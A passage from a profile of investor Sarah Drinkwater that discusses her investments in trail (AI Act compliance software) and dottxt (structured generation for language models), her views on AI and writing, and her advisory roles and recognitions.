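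trail's customers develop AI or use it in their business, and have to show that they meet rules such as the EU's AI Act. A free questionnaire works out which of the law's risk classes a particular use falls into and what the company must then do. The paid software automates much of the work that follows, including the technical documentation. In Munich Startup (2025), the product is credited with saving up to 80 per cent of the time spent on compliance, which is presumably trail's own estimate.

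Omidyar Network's Ethical Explorer Pack relied on workers who wanted to raise a concern. trail can sell to managers who don't, because they face penalties if they ignore the law. But a company can have good paperwork and still make a harmful product, and software that prepares it for an audit is no stricter than the rules it is based on.

dottxt, also written .txt, works on a more technical problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of possibilities. Its answer may therefore read well but arrive in a form that another program can't use, such as a date written out in a sentence when a database expects eight digits. dottxt's method, structured generation, removes every token that would break the required format before the model chooses. At each step of writing the date, only digits would remain available. .txt's *txt raises $11.9M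 to make AI speak computer* contrasts this with repairing broken answers afterwards.

A correctly formatted date can still be wrong. One use suggested in Tech.eu's *dottxt raises $11.9M to enhance LLM interaction capabilities* (2024) is searching many CVs for particular experience. A correctly formatted shortlist could be as unfair as any other, so an employer would still need the kind of check that the pack's algorithmic bias card was meant to prompt.

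dottxt is also a good test of Drinkwater's theory about community. Its founders gave away their code, and by October 2024 people had downloaded it more than 3 million times, 600,000 of them in the previous month. OpenAI and Cohere, which build language models themselves, had publicly cited their use of it. This shows how quickly free code can spread, but it also means that potential competitors could use it. dottxt sells a faster, proprietary version as well, so its protection doesn't come from the community alone. Downloads are a poor measure of community in any case, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same code many times.

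Drinkwater does not appear to have publicly linked either investment to her responsible technology work. Tech.eu's reports quote other investors, and in the one about trail, Mohamed Nanabhay of Mozilla Ventures connects his own fund's investment to trustworthy AI. Her website does say that many more technologies should "centre privacy" and that she prefers products that keep their users active. A link to her earlier work is plausible, especially for trail, but she may have backed both companies mainly because she expected them to grow.

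### Her remarks on AI

In 2024 Drinkwater told Maddyness that she was less interested in a technology than in the problem it solved and for whom. She thought AI might be a "paradigm shift", but described its advances that year as "often in search of an enterprise use case", a use that businesses would pay for. She had already backed two companies selling to businesses that used AI, so her doubt was about where the value lay. The website has a more enthusiastic tone and names the image generator Midjourney and Waymo's driverless cars as technologies that felt like magic when she first tried them.

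In the Chief Word Officer interview of about September 2025, she spoke more personally about how she used AI. A tool called Granola took notes on all her calls and passed them to her contacts database. She had used Anthropic's Claude for research and found that AI could be good at starting a train of thought. But she would not paste AI text into an investment memo, because she worked out what she believed by writing. She compared writing to exercise, much as she had compared responsibility to a muscle in 2020.

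This makes sense for someone in her position. If a model wrote the memo, Drinkwater could approve a fluent argument without noticing that she didn't believe it, and no partner would be there to ask whether she did. This reasoning applies less well to routine documents, where the writer already knows what to say, and she did not extend it to them.

The interviewer then raised how generative AI encourages people to summarise and remix what they read. Drinkwater replied that reading and writing were becoming "a kind of luxury good". She expected a small group to keep the habit of close attention and many others to lack the time or see no need. She mentioned her rural Irish background and a grandmother who left school at 12, and said she could not accept that mass literacy might last only a hundred years. She believed that people who can't construct a letter or an argument lose power.

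Her concern extended beyond AI to children who spend a lot of time on iPads and whose parents don't read. She offered observations rather than data. Her argument about power is stronger, because a tenant who relies on a model to write a complaint may get a better letter but find it harder to judge whether the letter makes her case.

The Odin podcast may be more recent. Its host concluded from the conversation that understanding how people behave matters even more when anyone can build software quickly with AI. He also reported her view that startups often fail before the money runs out, because the founders fall out or stop believing in the company. Both points fit the belief, stated on her website, that some of the hardest problems are social.

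### Roles and recognitions

Most of the evidence for Drinkwater's advisory roles comes from Drinkwater herself. Dealroom, a database of startups and investors, lists one directorship in a profile labelled "Claimed", which normally means that the person it describes has taken control of it.

| Role or recognition | Date | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomico angel programme | 2020–2021, or 2020–2022 | Women's health technology directory; F4 Fund | Biographies only |
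| Adviser to Protocol Labs and Zoe | Before or during 2024 | Maddyness | Her own account |
| Adviser on Filecoin and Gitcoin | Before or during 2024 | The European VC | Podcast biography |
| Non-executive director, Mind Foundry | Undated | Dealroom | Claimed profile only |
| Finalist, Newcomer of the Year, European VC Awards | 2024 | The European VC | The awards' organiser |

Protocol Labs created Filecoin, a network for renting out spare computer storage, and Gitcoin helps fund open-source software. Both need outside contributors to be useful, as Google Maps did. Zoe sells a nutrition programme. F4 Fund describes Drinkwater as "ex-Protocol Labs", which could suggest a staff job, but in her own writing she mentions only advising the company. Mind Foundry is an AI company from Oxford, so a seat on its board would be relevant to her work on responsible technology if the company confirmed it.

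Drinkwater's best-supported recognition is her place on the shortlist for the European VC Awards. *Sarah Drinkwater, solo GP at Common Magic on community as investment focus* (2024), published by The European VC, which ran the awards, introduces her as a finalist. According to Startups Magazine's *Announcing The European VC Awards*, the newcomer category was for funds that had reached their first close in the past year, the point at which a fund accepts its first group of investors and can usually start investing. The organisers invited nominations from across the industry, and a panel from institutions that invest in venture funds judged them. The prize recognised "innovative approach and early success", which could hardly include profits from selling companies when a fund was about a year old.
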